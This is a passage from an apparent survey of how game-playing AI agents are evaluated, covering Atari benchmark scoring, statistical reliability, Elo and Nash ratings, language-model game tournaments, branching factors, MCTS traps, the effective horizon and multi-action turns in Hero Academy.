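R2D2 and MuZero were earlier DeepMind agents. MuZero comes first on the mean and the median but last on the capped mean. It scored 27,469% in Beam Rider but did no better than random play in Venture. The best agent depends on whether a researcher cares more about very high scores or about avoiding failures, and a single average does not show this.

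Agent57's 78 billion frames are about 41 years of play at 60 frames per second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced an agent called MEME that beat the human reference on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days. The factor of 200 in the title compares the frames each agent needed to beat the reference on every game. On average across the games, MEME needed 63 times fewer frames than Agent57, and in Road Runner only nine times fewer.

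### Two hours of play

The other way to measure efficiency is to fix the amount of play and compare scores. The Atari 100k benchmark, from 2019, allows 100,000 decisions on each of 26 games. This is just under two hours of play, about as long as the human tester practised. Kapturowski and colleagues object that such a small budget encourages researchers to concentrate on games where rewards are easy to find, since an agent is unlikely to learn anything useful in the others.

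*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) reports an average of 0.96 on this benchmark for its agent, MeanQ-BBF, and 0.84 for BBF, the 2023 agent it builds on. These are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. With two hours of experience, MeanQ-BBF is thus close to the human reference on average across the middle half of results, though not on every game.

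Other recent papers still use the older budget of 200 million frames. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) compares its agent, Wayfarer, with DreamerV3, which trains partly inside its own learned simulation of a game. The paper's main results use the last tenth of training. When the paper averages over all of training on a set of hard games, Wayfarer's relative position improves, and it matches or beats DreamerV3 on every summary measure. Averaging over all of training favors agents that learn early, even if slower ones eventually catch up.

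Atari has therefore become mainly a test of how quickly and reliably agents learn. Passing the human reference score with unlimited play no longer distinguishes the leading agents, a ceiling effect also seen in some GVGAI games.

### How good was the human player?

The human reference is weaker than "human level" suggests. The standard human scores come from one games tester at DeepMind, who trained for two hours on each game and then played about 20 episodes. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues paid online participants to play four games new to them for at least 15 minutes each. On three of the games, people reached the tester's level within that time. The comparison somewhat favors the participants, because the study plotted each person's best score so far against the tester's average, but it suggests two hours of practice had not made the tester an expert.

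*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) proposed human world records as the reference instead. On the ordinary scale, the record holders have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%, while Rainbow has a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%. When the records are set to 100%, Rainbow has a median of 4.2% and beats the record in only two games.

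Toromanoff and colleagues also objected to the usual limit of 30 minutes per episode, while record holders played for hours. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score depends mainly on how long it may play, and several agents get almost identical scores. In their stricter tests, Rainbow beat the record in three games with no time limit, compared with none at five minutes, but its median normalized score was still only 2.83%.

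Badia and colleagues accept that the tester's scores may understate what people can do, but defend them as a standard of reasonable play. How much the scores may understate human ability also varies by game. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the tester −4,337 and a perfect run −3,272, so even a perfect agent would reach only 108%, too little to offset a score of thousands of per cent in another game.

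The gap between agents and the human world records has narrowed since 2019. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports mean scores for the agent LBC of 11,236% on the ordinary scale and 76.67% on the capped world-record scale. On average, LBC scores far above the tester but below the record holders, so whether it is "superhuman" depends on which humans it is compared with.

Papers sometimes use different human reference scores for the same game. The table in the 2026 Pong paper gives the human score for Alien as 7,127.7, while *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) uses 6,371.3. An agent that scored 4,000 points would have a human-normalized score of 55% with the first figure and 61% with the second.

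### Few runs and changing rules

Two papers can also report different scores for the same algorithm. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) lists median scores over 53 games after 200 million frames. The original Rainbow scores 231%, but the version in Dopamine, a public software library, omits some of Rainbow's parts and scores 145.8%. DQN scores 79.3%.

Some of these differences come from the test procedure. Machado and colleagues found that some researchers ended a training episode when the agent lost a life, while others ended it only when the game was over. Some also counted training in episodes and others in frames. Many Atari papers reported the score of the best version of the agent from any point in training. Scores vary by chance, so the best of many measurements is almost always higher than the typical one. The original emulator was also completely predictable, so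 agents could memorise sequences of moves.

Changing the evaluation rules can shift scores almost as much as years of progress. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under the rules that Machado and colleagues recommended, and its median on the world-record scale fell from 4.20% to 2.61%. This 1.59-point drop is close to the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both trained under the same rules. Recht (2018), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning with Performance Profiles*, reanalysed results from Machado and colleagues and concluded that, under equal conditions, DQN did not look much better than a simple learning method with hand-designed features.

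Training also takes so much computation that most papers repeat it only a few times. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five published algorithms 100 times on each game in Atari 100k. They then drew small samples from those runs to see what a paper with only a few runs would have reported. The median varied so much between samples that chance alone could produce apparent improvements.

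They also found that one published ranking depended on the test procedure. Two agents, CURL and SUNRISE, had seemed clearly better than an older one called DER. But their papers had reported the best result during training, while DER's score came from the end of training. When they scored DER by its best result too, most of the gap disappeared.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which pools the normalised scores of all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the eight scores 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.1, 2 and 40, the interquartile mean is the average of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.1, or 0.65, while the ordinary mean is 5.6. The interquartile mean varies less than the median from one set of runs to the next because it uses half of the results instead of only the middle one or two.

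They also advised researchers to report a confidence interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which a program thousands of times redraws each game's runs at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages. It reflects luck in training but not the choice of games, because every redraw uses the same games.

*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) shows how much the choice of average still matters. It reports 56 games with three runs each, and scores as multiples of the human reference:

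| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9.49 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
| IMPALA | 16.55 | 2.33 | 3.17 |
| IMPALA-Macro | 18.01 | 2.36 | 2.69 |
| RL-D² | 31.33 | 4.09 | 4.98 |

RL-D², the paper's own agent, leads in every column. IMPALA-Macro, a variant of DeepMind's IMPALA agent, has a higher mean than IMPALA but a lower interquartile mean, and the confidence intervals do not overlap on either measure. More runs would not settle which agent is better, because the two averages measure different things.

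For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues also recommended performance profiles, curves that show what share of runs exceeds each score. An agent whose curve is higher throughout is ahead at every score level. Two other measures from their paper now appear regularly, for instance in *From Observations to Events* (2026). The optimality gap is the average shortfall below the human reference, so, like the capped mean, it penalises failures. The probability of improvement is the chance that one agent beats another on a randomly chosen game.

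### Five games instead of 57

Atari experiments take a lot of computing time, which encourages small samples. Toromanoff and colleagues needed about a week on one graphics processor for each game, or more than a year for a single run of all 61 games in their suite. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) looked for a smaller set of games that could stand in for the usual 57. They collected published scores for many algorithms and used a regression on the logarithms of the scores to test how well small groups of games predicted the median over all 57. The best five were Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert, which estimated the full median to within about 10%.

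Five games are enough to predict the median because agents' scores on many Atari games are correlated. Stephenson and colleagues chose the small GVGAI set in the previous section for a different purpose, to tell agents apart. Because Atari-5 predicts a median, it can miss failures on the hardest games, and an agent that never scores in Montezuma's Revenge can still have an excellent Atari-5 result. The regression is also based on past algorithms, so its prediction might be wrong for an agent with unusual strengths.

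### Ratings from matches

In two-player games there is no need for a human reference, because the opponents provide the scale. The most common summary is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. The expected result for player A against player B, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Players with equal ratings are each expected to score 50%, and a player with a 200-point lead is expected to score 76%. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual result − expected result), where K is a constant. If K is 20, a player expected to score 76% gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat.

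Elo gives each agent a single number, so it assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to the next. Some games contain cycles, as rock-paper-scissors does. Suppose A beats B in 75% of their games, B beats C in 75% and C beats A in 75%. Each agent wins half its games overall, so all three have the same rating, and Elo wrongly predicts 50% for every match.

Copies of an agent make the problem worse. Suppose someone enters a second copy of C in the same tournament, and each copy wins half of its games against the other. B now has two opponents it usually beats, so its average rises to 58%, and A has two it usually loses to, so its average falls to 42%. Although no agent has become better or worse, ratings fitted to these results put B about 88 points above A. That gap implies that B should win 62% of their games, but it wins 25%. Averages over Atari games have the same weakness, because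 a suite with several similar games favours agents that are good at them.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging as a repair. It works as follows:

1. Convert each pair's win rate p into ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 for an even match, 1.10 for 75% and −1.10 for 25%.
2. Imagine a game in which two people each choose an agent to play for them, and treat these numbers as the payoffs.
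3. Find the Nash equilibrium, a mixture of agents that no other choice can beat on average. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
4. Rate each agent by its average payoff against that mixture.

In the cycle, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a third of the weight each, and every agent has a rating of 0. If a copy of C enters, the two copies share C's third and all the ratings stay at 0, so entering duplicates can't change the ranking.

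The repair has a drawback when one agent beats all the others. The equilibrium then puts all its weight on that agent, so the other agents' ratings depend only on their results against it, not on their results against one another.

### Language models play each other

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, opened Game Arena in August 2025 to compare language models through matches. The first event was a chess knockout for eight models without access to chess engines. A model that kept proposing illegal moves forfeited the game. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4.

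A 4–0 score is less conclusive than it sounds, because the Wilson interval, a standard range for the true win rate, runs from 51% to 100% for four wins in four games. In a knockout, most pairs of models also never play each other, so the results cannot reveal a cycle. Kaggle therefore bases its standing leaderboard on many more games between every pair. By February 2026, when it added poker and the bluffing game Werewolf, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings. Developers have since released newer models, so these ratings only show the standings at that time.

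### A tournament with predictions in advance

Lucca, an independent researcher, addressed several of these weaknesses in a much smaller tournament. For *Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026), he wrote a new strategy game called hexfolk in November 2026, so that its rules could not have been in any model's training data. Two players build cities and armies on an island of 11 by 11 hexagons. A player wins by capturing the enemy capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds. Both players see everything.

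Lucca wrote down the questions and expected answers before playing the test games, and recorded each later amendment. A number called a seed determines the map and the dice. He used seeds 1 to 1,000 for development and kept 100 others for the final test. Each pair of agents played on some or all of the test seeds, twice per seed, once from each side, so that neither benefited from a better starting position. He counted one agent as better than another only if the Wilson intervals of their win rates did not overlap. When an agent made an illegal move, the referee counted it and ended the agent's turn without correcting the move.

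Five simple programs that use no language model served as reference players. They finished in the order Lucca had predicted. A search program that simulates several turns ahead came first, followed by the game's own AI, a short list of priorities called "rule", a program that looks one action ahead, and random play. The models' results against two of these references were:

| Agent | Wins against random play | Wins against "rule" |
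|---|---|---|
| Search program | 100% | 95% |
| Nimble (decision model) | 100% | 40% |
| Gemini (decision model) | 80% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal moves only | 10% | 0% |
| Ministral 3B, legal moves only | 2% | 0% |
| Llama and Ministral, free text | 0% | 0% |

A decision model chooses among listed options instead of writing text. The search program played 200 games in each pairing, using all 100 test seeds, and the models played 50 games in each, using 25 of those seeds.

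When Llama and Ministral could write any move they liked, 98% of their decisions were invalid, while Lucca had expected 10% to 50%. When they could choose only from a numbered list of legal moves, they made no invalid ones, so a benchmark that reported only legality would have scored them as perfect. Yet they lost to random play, which Lucca had expected them to beat. One reason is that they often ended their turns early. Llama made 0.9 moves per turn besides "end turn" and Ministral made 0.4, against 2.8 for random play. "End turn" always came last in the list, so Lucca tested whether the order mattered by shuffling the options for two locally run models. As he had predicted, their win rates against random play did not change by more than chance could explain.

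The reference players' results also show how the rating methods behave in practice. Counting draws as half a win, the game's AI scored 66.5% against "rule", and "rule" scored 69.5% against the one-step program. From these scores, Elo would predict about 82% for the AI against the one-step program, but the AI scored 72%. Nash averaging does worse. Because the search program beat every other player, only results against it would count. The one-step program scored 9.5% against it and the game's AI 8.75%, so Nash averaging would rank the one-step program marginally ahead, even though the AI beat it by 143 games to 54.

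Because of cost, Lucca did not test any frontier models. Fifty games were also too few for close comparisons. Nimble won 20 games against "rule" and lost 27. The Wilson interval for its win rate is 27.6% to 53.8%, so Nimble may be clearly weaker than the list of priorities or just as good.

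## Branching factor, game length and delayed reward

The best player in the hexfolk tournament was a program that simulated several turns ahead. How far ahead such a program can look depends mainly on the game's branching factor and depth. The branching factor, b, is the average number of new states reachable from a state in one move. The depth, d, is the number of moves in a game, counting both players' moves. A game with b options at every step has b² possible sequences of two moves, b³ of three, and b^d complete games. The diagram of all these sequences is called the game tree.

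The usual estimates are b = 35 and d = 80 for chess, and b = 250 and d = 150 for Go. They give about 10^123 possible games of chess and 10^360 of Go. There are far fewer distinct positions, because players can reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of positions at about 10^47 for chess and 10^170 for Go. In noughts and crosses, there are 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares but only 5,478 legal positions, or 765 if rotations and reflections count as the same. Programs therefore store positions they have already examined. Chess is still too large to search completely, since examining 10^47 positions at a billionth of a second each would take more than 10^30 years.

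The same distinction gives two branching factors, which the computer scientist Richard Korf named. The edge branching factor is the average number of legal moves, and the node branching factor is the average number of new states those moves lead to. On the third move of noughts and crosses, the player has seven legal moves, so the edge branching factor is 7. Two moves can produce 72 positions, and three can produce 252, because the order of the two crosses doesn't matter. The node branching factor is 252 ÷ 72, or 3.5. The figures of 35 for chess and 250 for Go count legal moves, so they are edge branching factors.

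### What alpha-beta search saves

Alpha-beta pruning, the refinement of minimax search described earlier, avoids searching much of the tree. Suppose a program has found that its first move guarantees a value of 3. If it then finds a reply to its second move that would reduce the value to 2, it can ignore the opponent's other replies to that move, since the first move is already better.

The largest possible saving follows from what the program has to prove. To show that a position is worth at least a certain value, it needs only one good move at each of its own turns, but it must check every reply by the opponent. The number of lines it examines is therefore multiplied by 1, then by b, then by 1 again, and so on. To show that the position is worth no more than that value, it must check all its own moves and only one reply to each. The two proofs share one line, so together they need

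b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) credits the proof of this formula to the computer scientist Donald Knuth. With ten moves per position and a depth of six, the program examines 1,999 final positions instead of a million. The total grows roughly as b^(d/2), so a program can search about twice as deep in the same time.

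A program achieves this saving only if it always examines the best move first, and with the worst ordering it saves nothing. Good programs come close, examining the best move first in more than 90% of positions, according to *Learning to Play*. But even with perfect ordering, searching a whole game would mean examining about 10^62 final positions in chess and 10^180 in Go, so no program can search to the end from the opening.

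Chance makes the game tree wider. An attack in a wargame, for example, can lead to many different states depending on the damage to each side. The program has to weigh all these outcomes and can skip fewer branches. Goodman and colleagues, who give this example, consider this a key reason why the methods that worked for chess suit wargames less well.

### Counting the states of 103 Atari games

Researchers rarely calculate branching factors for video games. Nelson (2021), in *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games*, did so for 103 games in the Arcade Learning Environment. Each game has between 3 and 18 actions that have an effect, and the number of these actions is an upper limit on its branching factor. The true figure is often much lower because games ignore some input. In Q*bert, for example, the joystick does nothing while the character is in the air. Different inputs can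 also lead to the same state, as when a player turns a Tetris piece twice clockwise or twice anticlockwise.

Nelson first had to decide what counts as a distinct state. For most games, the console's 128 bytes of memory are enough to determine what can happen next. Six games, including Pong and Breakout, use a dial whose position is not in that memory, so Nelson added it to the state. The emulator's saved states would not have worked because they include the frame number, so the same situation at frames 5 and 6 would count as two states.

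A program then tried every possible sequence of inputs from the start of each game and counted the distinct states it had reached by each frame. It stopped at the first frame, f, at which the count, s, passed one million. Nelson estimated b by solving

1 + b + b² + … + b^f = s

The median was 1.19, and 79 of the 103 games were below 2. Some examples show how little the number of actions reveals:

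| Game | Actions | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|
| Haunted House (highest) | 18 | 7.70 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 18 | 1.45 |
| Breakout | 4 | 1.30 |
| Atlantis | 4 | 1.19 |
| Krull | 18 | 1.10 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 9 | 1.03 |
| Freeway | 3 | 1.02 |

A branching factor of 1.19 compounds to about 34,000 new states (1.19^60) after 60 frames, or one second of play. That is far fewer than the number of input sequences, which for a game with four actions is 4^60, or about 10^36. If an agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame, as is usual, each decision leads to at most about two new states on average, since 1.19⁴ is 2.0.

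Nelson leaves open whether the branching factor reflects difficulty. A low value might mean that most frames involve no real decision, which would justify acting less often. It might instead mean that a game needs quick reactions only at certain moments, which an average would hide. The method also samples very little of each game. With a branching factor of 1.19, the count passes a million after about 70 frames, so the estimate describes little more than the first second. For Haunted House, it covers about seven frames.

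In the Atari scores from Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo discussed earlier, every method beat the human player at Krull and none did at Ms. Pac-Man, although Krull has the slightly higher branching factor. Two games can't settle how well branching factor predicts difficulty, but they show that it does not reliably separate easy games from hard ones.

### Branching over a whole game

An average branching factor can also hide large changes during play. If a player holds 13 cards and may play any of them each turn, the number of options falls from 13 to 1, with an average of 7. Raising 7 to the power of 13 gives about 97 billion orders of play, but the true number is 13 × 12 × … × 1, or about 6 billion.

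In *Valet*, Goadrich, Morenville and Piette (2026) plot the number of options at each decision in a game instead of averaging them. Their test-bed is 21 traditional card games, from blackjack and cribbage to the Italian tarot game Scarto. The rules are all written in one description language so that research groups can test agents on identical versions. For each game, they recorded 100 plays by random players. In the plots for trick-taking games such as whist, the first player's options fall steadily as the hand shrinks, while the others usually have few options because they must follow suit. Most other games have plots with distinct shapes.

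Measured branching factor and game length depend on who is playing. In the first phase of the Swedish game Skitgubbe, good players try to keep few cards. Random players don't, so they have more options than real players would. Random players also make both Skitgubbe and rummy much longer than they should be, because they keep choosing moves that achieve nothing. Most of the other games last between 10 and 100 decisions.

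Goadrich and colleagues also replaced one random player with an MCTS player. At each decision, this player guessed the hidden cards ten times and searched each guess. It did better than random play in every game except Cuckoo. The gap was widest in rummy, where avoiding pointless moves makes a large difference. In Go Fish, which has some of the highest branching factors in the collection, MCTS was hardly better than random play, probably because it ignored what earlier moves had revealed about the other players' cards. A high branching factor therefore does not guarantee that a planning agent will clearly outperform a random one.

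### Traps

Two games with similar trees may still suit different search methods. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) tried to explain why MCTS had worked so well in Go but not in chess. They call a position a trap if the move just played gives the opponent a forced win. The level of a trap is the depth of that win, so in a level-1 trap the opponent can win on the next move.

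Traps are common in chess, where capturing one piece decides the game. Ramanujan and colleagues examined positions from 200 grandmaster games. After 47 moves, counting both players' moves, the player to move could fall into a trap of level 5 or less in about 12% of the positions. Such sudden endings are very unlikely in Go, where the result depends on territory over the whole board.

They then tested whether plain MCTS would notice the traps. It scores each move from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), so a move into a trap should score close to −1.

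| Level of trap | MCTS rating of its preferred move | MCTS rating of the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

MCTS still preferred another move in each of these four positions, but at levels 5 and 7 it rated a losing move almost the same as a good one. The problem remained when the search started inside the trap and examined ten times as many positions as minimax needed. The rating of a level-3 trap soon fell to −1, but ratings of level-5 traps stayed above −0.15, as did those of level-7 traps in several runs.

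The difference arises because minimax examines every line to a fixed depth and rejects a move if the opponent has even one winning reply, while MCTS averages the results of its simulations. If the opponent has 30 possible replies at each turn and has to find three exact moves in a row, choosing replies at random would succeed about once in 27,000 attempts. The selection rule should gradually steer simulations towards the winning replies, but it also sends many of them deep into other lines. In the level-5 trap, MCTS spent nearly 70% of its time on positions deeper than the trap.

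Changes to plain MCTS can remedy this weakness. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) reports that in the board game Breakthrough, MCTS could handle traps with either slightly better simulated play or a record of proven wins and losses. AlphaZero later combined MCTS with a neural network and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) estimates that this took about 2.3 trillion position evaluations, which would take a single high-end graphics card more than 20 years.

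In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) compared the effects of losing moves and the branching factor. They generated artificial two-player games in which they could set the number of moves and the critical rate, which is the chance that any alternative to a correct move gives up a won position. They ran MCTS on 500 of these games per setting, with between 10 and 100,000 simulations. In chess, 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9.

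When every alternative move lost, more simulations made MCTS choose worse moves, whatever the branching factor. At a critical rate of 0.9, this happened mainly in games with more moves to choose from and when MCTS explored more widely. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. The critical rate therefore had the strongest influence, ahead of the branching factor. Alpha-beta search had the same problem at critical rates of 0.7 and above, so it isn't necessarily safer. The artificial games leave out much of the structure of real games, and Nguyen and Ramanujan don't show that more search makes MCTS worse in chess.

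### Delayed reward

A learning agent has no tree to search, and its main difficulty may be finding a reward at all. The standard example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the first points come from a key on the far side of the opening room. To reach it, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a gap by rope and avoid a rolling skull, and a single mistake can be fatal. DQN scored nothing on the game in 2015. An agent that never reaches the key gets no reward to learn from, a problem that Agent57 addressed with policies that explore.

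A late reward is not always a serious problem. Suppose two games each have 20 decisions, with two possible actions at each, one of them correct. Both have a branching factor of 2 and about a million possible action sequences. In the first game, every correct action earns a point, but the player receives the total only at the end. In the second, the player earns a single point for getting all 20 right and otherwise nothing.

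Suppose an agent tries each opening action and then plays randomly to the end. In the first game, the correct opening averages 10.5 points and the wrong one 9.5, and a few dozen attempts will usually reveal the difference. In the second game, the correct opening earns a reward only once in 524,288 attempts on average. The first game has a delayed reward, while the second has a sparse one, meaning almost all play earns nothing.

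### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, turned this idea into a measure. It is based on a simple method that works as follows:

1. From the current state, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, play randomly to the end of the game, and repeat this m times.
3. Find the sequence with the highest average total reward, and fix its first action as the choice for this step.
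4. Move on to the next step and repeat.

The effective horizon, H, is the smallest possible value of

k + log_A m

where A is the number of actions and m is the number of random playouts the method needs to find an optimal way of playing at least half the time. The method takes T² × A^H game steps in total, where T is the length of the game. In the first of the two imaginary games, k = 1 and m = 32 are enough, so H is at most 6 and the method needs no more than about 26,000 steps. In the second, H is about 20, as long as the game itself, and the method needs around 400 million.

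To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a data set of 155 environments without chance events. It contains 67 environments from Atari, 55 levels from a collection of automatically generated games called Procgen, and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid, the family that includes the key game from the first section. A program listed every state in each environment, up to tens of millions per environment. To make this possible, the researchers limited the length of some games, and the longest had 200 steps.

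They found that choosing the action with the best average result under random play was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. They then trained DQN and PPO, another widely used learning algorithm, for five million steps. PPO found an optimal way of playing in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The table shows how well several measures predicted the two algorithms' results. Correlation compares each measure's ranking of the environments with the number of steps the algorithm needed. Accuracy is the share of environments for which the measure correctly predicted whether the algorithm would succeed.

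| Measure | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and length only (A^T) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% | 76% |
| Number of states | 0.26 | 0.31 | 67% | 77% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 75% | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% | 86% |

The first row, the learning agent's counterpart of b^d, predicts little. The planning window is the number of steps of reward an agent must consider to choose correctly, ignoring everything later. The effective horizon does better in every column, though by only one point in the last. DQN succeeded in 117 of the 155 environments, so always guessing "success" would already have been right 75% of the time.

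The effective horizon can also reflect a change in rewards that leaves the game's tree the same. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid environments with extra intermediate rewards. The change in training time predicted by the effective horizon had a modest correlation with the actual change, at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning window did better for DQN, at 0.70. Measures based on actions, length or number of states cannot predict any change here, because the extra rewards do not affect them.

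The original test left out chance. The same research group added it in a second study, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), by giving the game a 25% chance of repeating the previous action at each step. They also replaced the simple method, which memorises a fixed sequence of moves, with a version that uses a neural network. PPO solved 96 of the 155 environments, DQN 76, the new method 69 and the original method 26. The new method solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because the researchers adjusted its settings separately for each environment.

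*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves part of the idea for games without chance in which no two sequences of moves lead to the same state and the only reward is for success at the end. In these games, an action's value under random play is the probability that random moves after it lead to success. If the value is above zero, success must still be possible, so an agent that always picks the highest value never leaves a winning path. The values can still be hard to measure. The game with one correct sequence of 20 actions meets all these conditions, but random play finds the reward only about once in a million attempts.

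The effective horizon is limited in practice mainly because calculating it exactly requires listing every state in a game, which is impossible for full-length Atari games. It also ignores generalisation, the ability to apply what works in one state to similar ones. It is therefore more useful for explaining why learning agents fail in some environments than for screening new games.

### Complexity and strategic depth

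None of these measures captures what players mean when they call a game deep. Complexity usually refers to the size of a game, such as its number of states, moves or rules, while strategic depth is about how much there is to learn. Stephenson, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, in *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth*, describe a proposal by the game designer Frank Lantz and others that a deep game keeps producing challenging problems after many hours of play. Snakes and ladders has no depth in this sense. Its dice can produce an enormous number of different games, but the players never make a choice, so skill cannot affect the result and the game's information gain would be zero.

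Lantz and colleagues consider depth an objective property of a game, but Stephenson and colleagues argue that both depth and complexity depend on who is playing. A player good at long-term planning, one good at judging probabilities and one good at bluffing would disagree about which game is hardest. Evidence from search algorithms supports this view, since minimax could easily find traps in chess that plain MCTS missed. But a game without choices is shallow for everyone, and noughts and crosses offers every player less to learn than StarCraft.

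Stephenson and colleagues suggest testing many agents on benchmark games and comparing how their results improve with more resources, such as computing time. In a deep game, each increase in resources would keep producing a stronger player. The GVGAI experiment with larger MCTS budgets was a small test of this kind, but we can't tell from its meagre gains alone whether the games were shallow or MCTS was the wrong method for them.

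## Turns made of several actions

In chess and Go, a player makes one move and the opponent replies. In many strategy games, such as Risk, Civilization and the board game Arimaa, a player makes several moves before the opponent can respond. A player with 30 legal actions at each step and five actions per turn can play a turn in 30^5, or 24.3 million, ways. Even with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta search would have to examine about 49 million final positions to cover one turn and one reply.

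Many of these sequences contain the same actions in a different order. Five units that each act once without affecting one another can act in 120 orders, all leading to the same state. If all 30 actions were independent and a player could use each only once, there would be 142,506 distinct turns. But order often matters, since a unit may have to move before it can attack.

Planning a long turn also differs from planning a long game. In a game of single moves, an agent can plan its later moves loosely because it will choose again after seeing the opponent's reply. The opponent doesn't act during a turn, and if the game has no chance or hidden information, the agent learns nothing new between its first action and its last. The last action matters as much as the first, so the agent has to choose all its actions together.

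### Hero Academy

Much of the evidence comes from Hero Academy, a two-player tactics game. *Online Evolution for Multi-Action Adversarial Games* (Justesen, Mahlmann and Togelius, 2016) uses a simplified copy without the chance events and hidden cards, to study multi-action turns alone. Players fight on a board of 9 by 5 squares with units such as knights, archers and clerics, who can heal. A player wins by eliminating the enemy's units or destroying their crystals. Players get five action points each turn, and each action, such as deploying a unit, moving, attacking or healing, uses one point. One unit may act several times in a turn.

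*Playing Multi-Action Adversarial Games* (Justesen, Mahlmann and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how the actions in a turn depend on one another. A cleric moves and then heals a knocked-down knight twice. The knight is on a special square that doubles damage to crystals while the knight is standing, so once it is healed, an archer can deliver a fatal strike. The last action deploys a new unit. Much of the benefit of healing the knight comes from the archer's later attack.

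The researchers counted the options in a recorded game and estimated that a player has about 60 legal actions at each step, which makes 778 million possible sequences per turn. If each player takes 40 turns, there are about 10^711 possible games, compared with Claude Shannon's estimate of 10^120 for chess.

All the agents judged a state by the difference in value between the two sides' units. The value of a standing unit is its current health plus twice its maximum health, with bonuses for equipment and for the square it occupies. A unit at its full health of 800 with no bonuses is worth 2,400. Losing 400 health lowers this to 2,000, and losing the other 400 lowers it to 0. The formula therefore favours finishing off a damaged unit over spreading attacks across several.

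### Searching one action at a time

The simplest agent, Greedy Action, tries every legal action, plays the one that leads to the best state, and repeats until it has used its five action points. It needs only about 300 evaluations per turn, but it misses combinations whose first action looks weak on its own.

Beam search is a standard compromise that keeps several partial turns instead of one. With 30 legal actions and room for 100 partial turns, it evaluates all 30 first actions and all 900 pairs, and keeps the best 100 pairs. It then tries all 30 actions after each of those, keeps the best 100 results, and repeats this until the turn ends. A five-action turn takes 9,930 evaluations, but the method still discards openings whose benefit appears only on the fourth or fifth action. The Hero Academy experiments did not include beam search.

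Greedy Turn, a search method, examines complete turns one after another and keeps the best. It tries promising actions first and skips states it has already seen. Even with a minute to search, it rarely finishes except early or late in the game.

If MCTS used one branch per complete turn, the root of the tree would have hundreds of millions of children, so Justesen and colleagues used one branch per action. The opponent's moves begin on the sixth level. Because the players don't alternate after every action, the program has to check who made each move before it adds or subtracts a result. Simulations ran only to the end of a turn, where the formula scored the state.

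With six seconds per turn, MCTS ran an average of 258,488 simulations. Spread evenly over 60 options per step, these would barely have covered the first three actions. The tree grew unevenly, and its end points were 4.86 actions deep on average, but it contained only 201 different outcomes of a complete turn. Its deepest line averaged 6.38 actions, so the search hardly considered the opponent's reply.

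### Evolving a whole turn

The 2016 paper proposed applying the evolutionary planning described earlier to a complete turn. Later papers call this online evolutionary planning (OEP). Each sequence, or genome, is a five-action turn, and its fitness is the formula's score for the state at the end of the turn. The program starts with 100 random legal turns. In each round, it discards the lower-scoring half and builds new turns by crossover, taking each action from one of two surviving parents. It also mutates about one new turn in ten by replacing an action at random.

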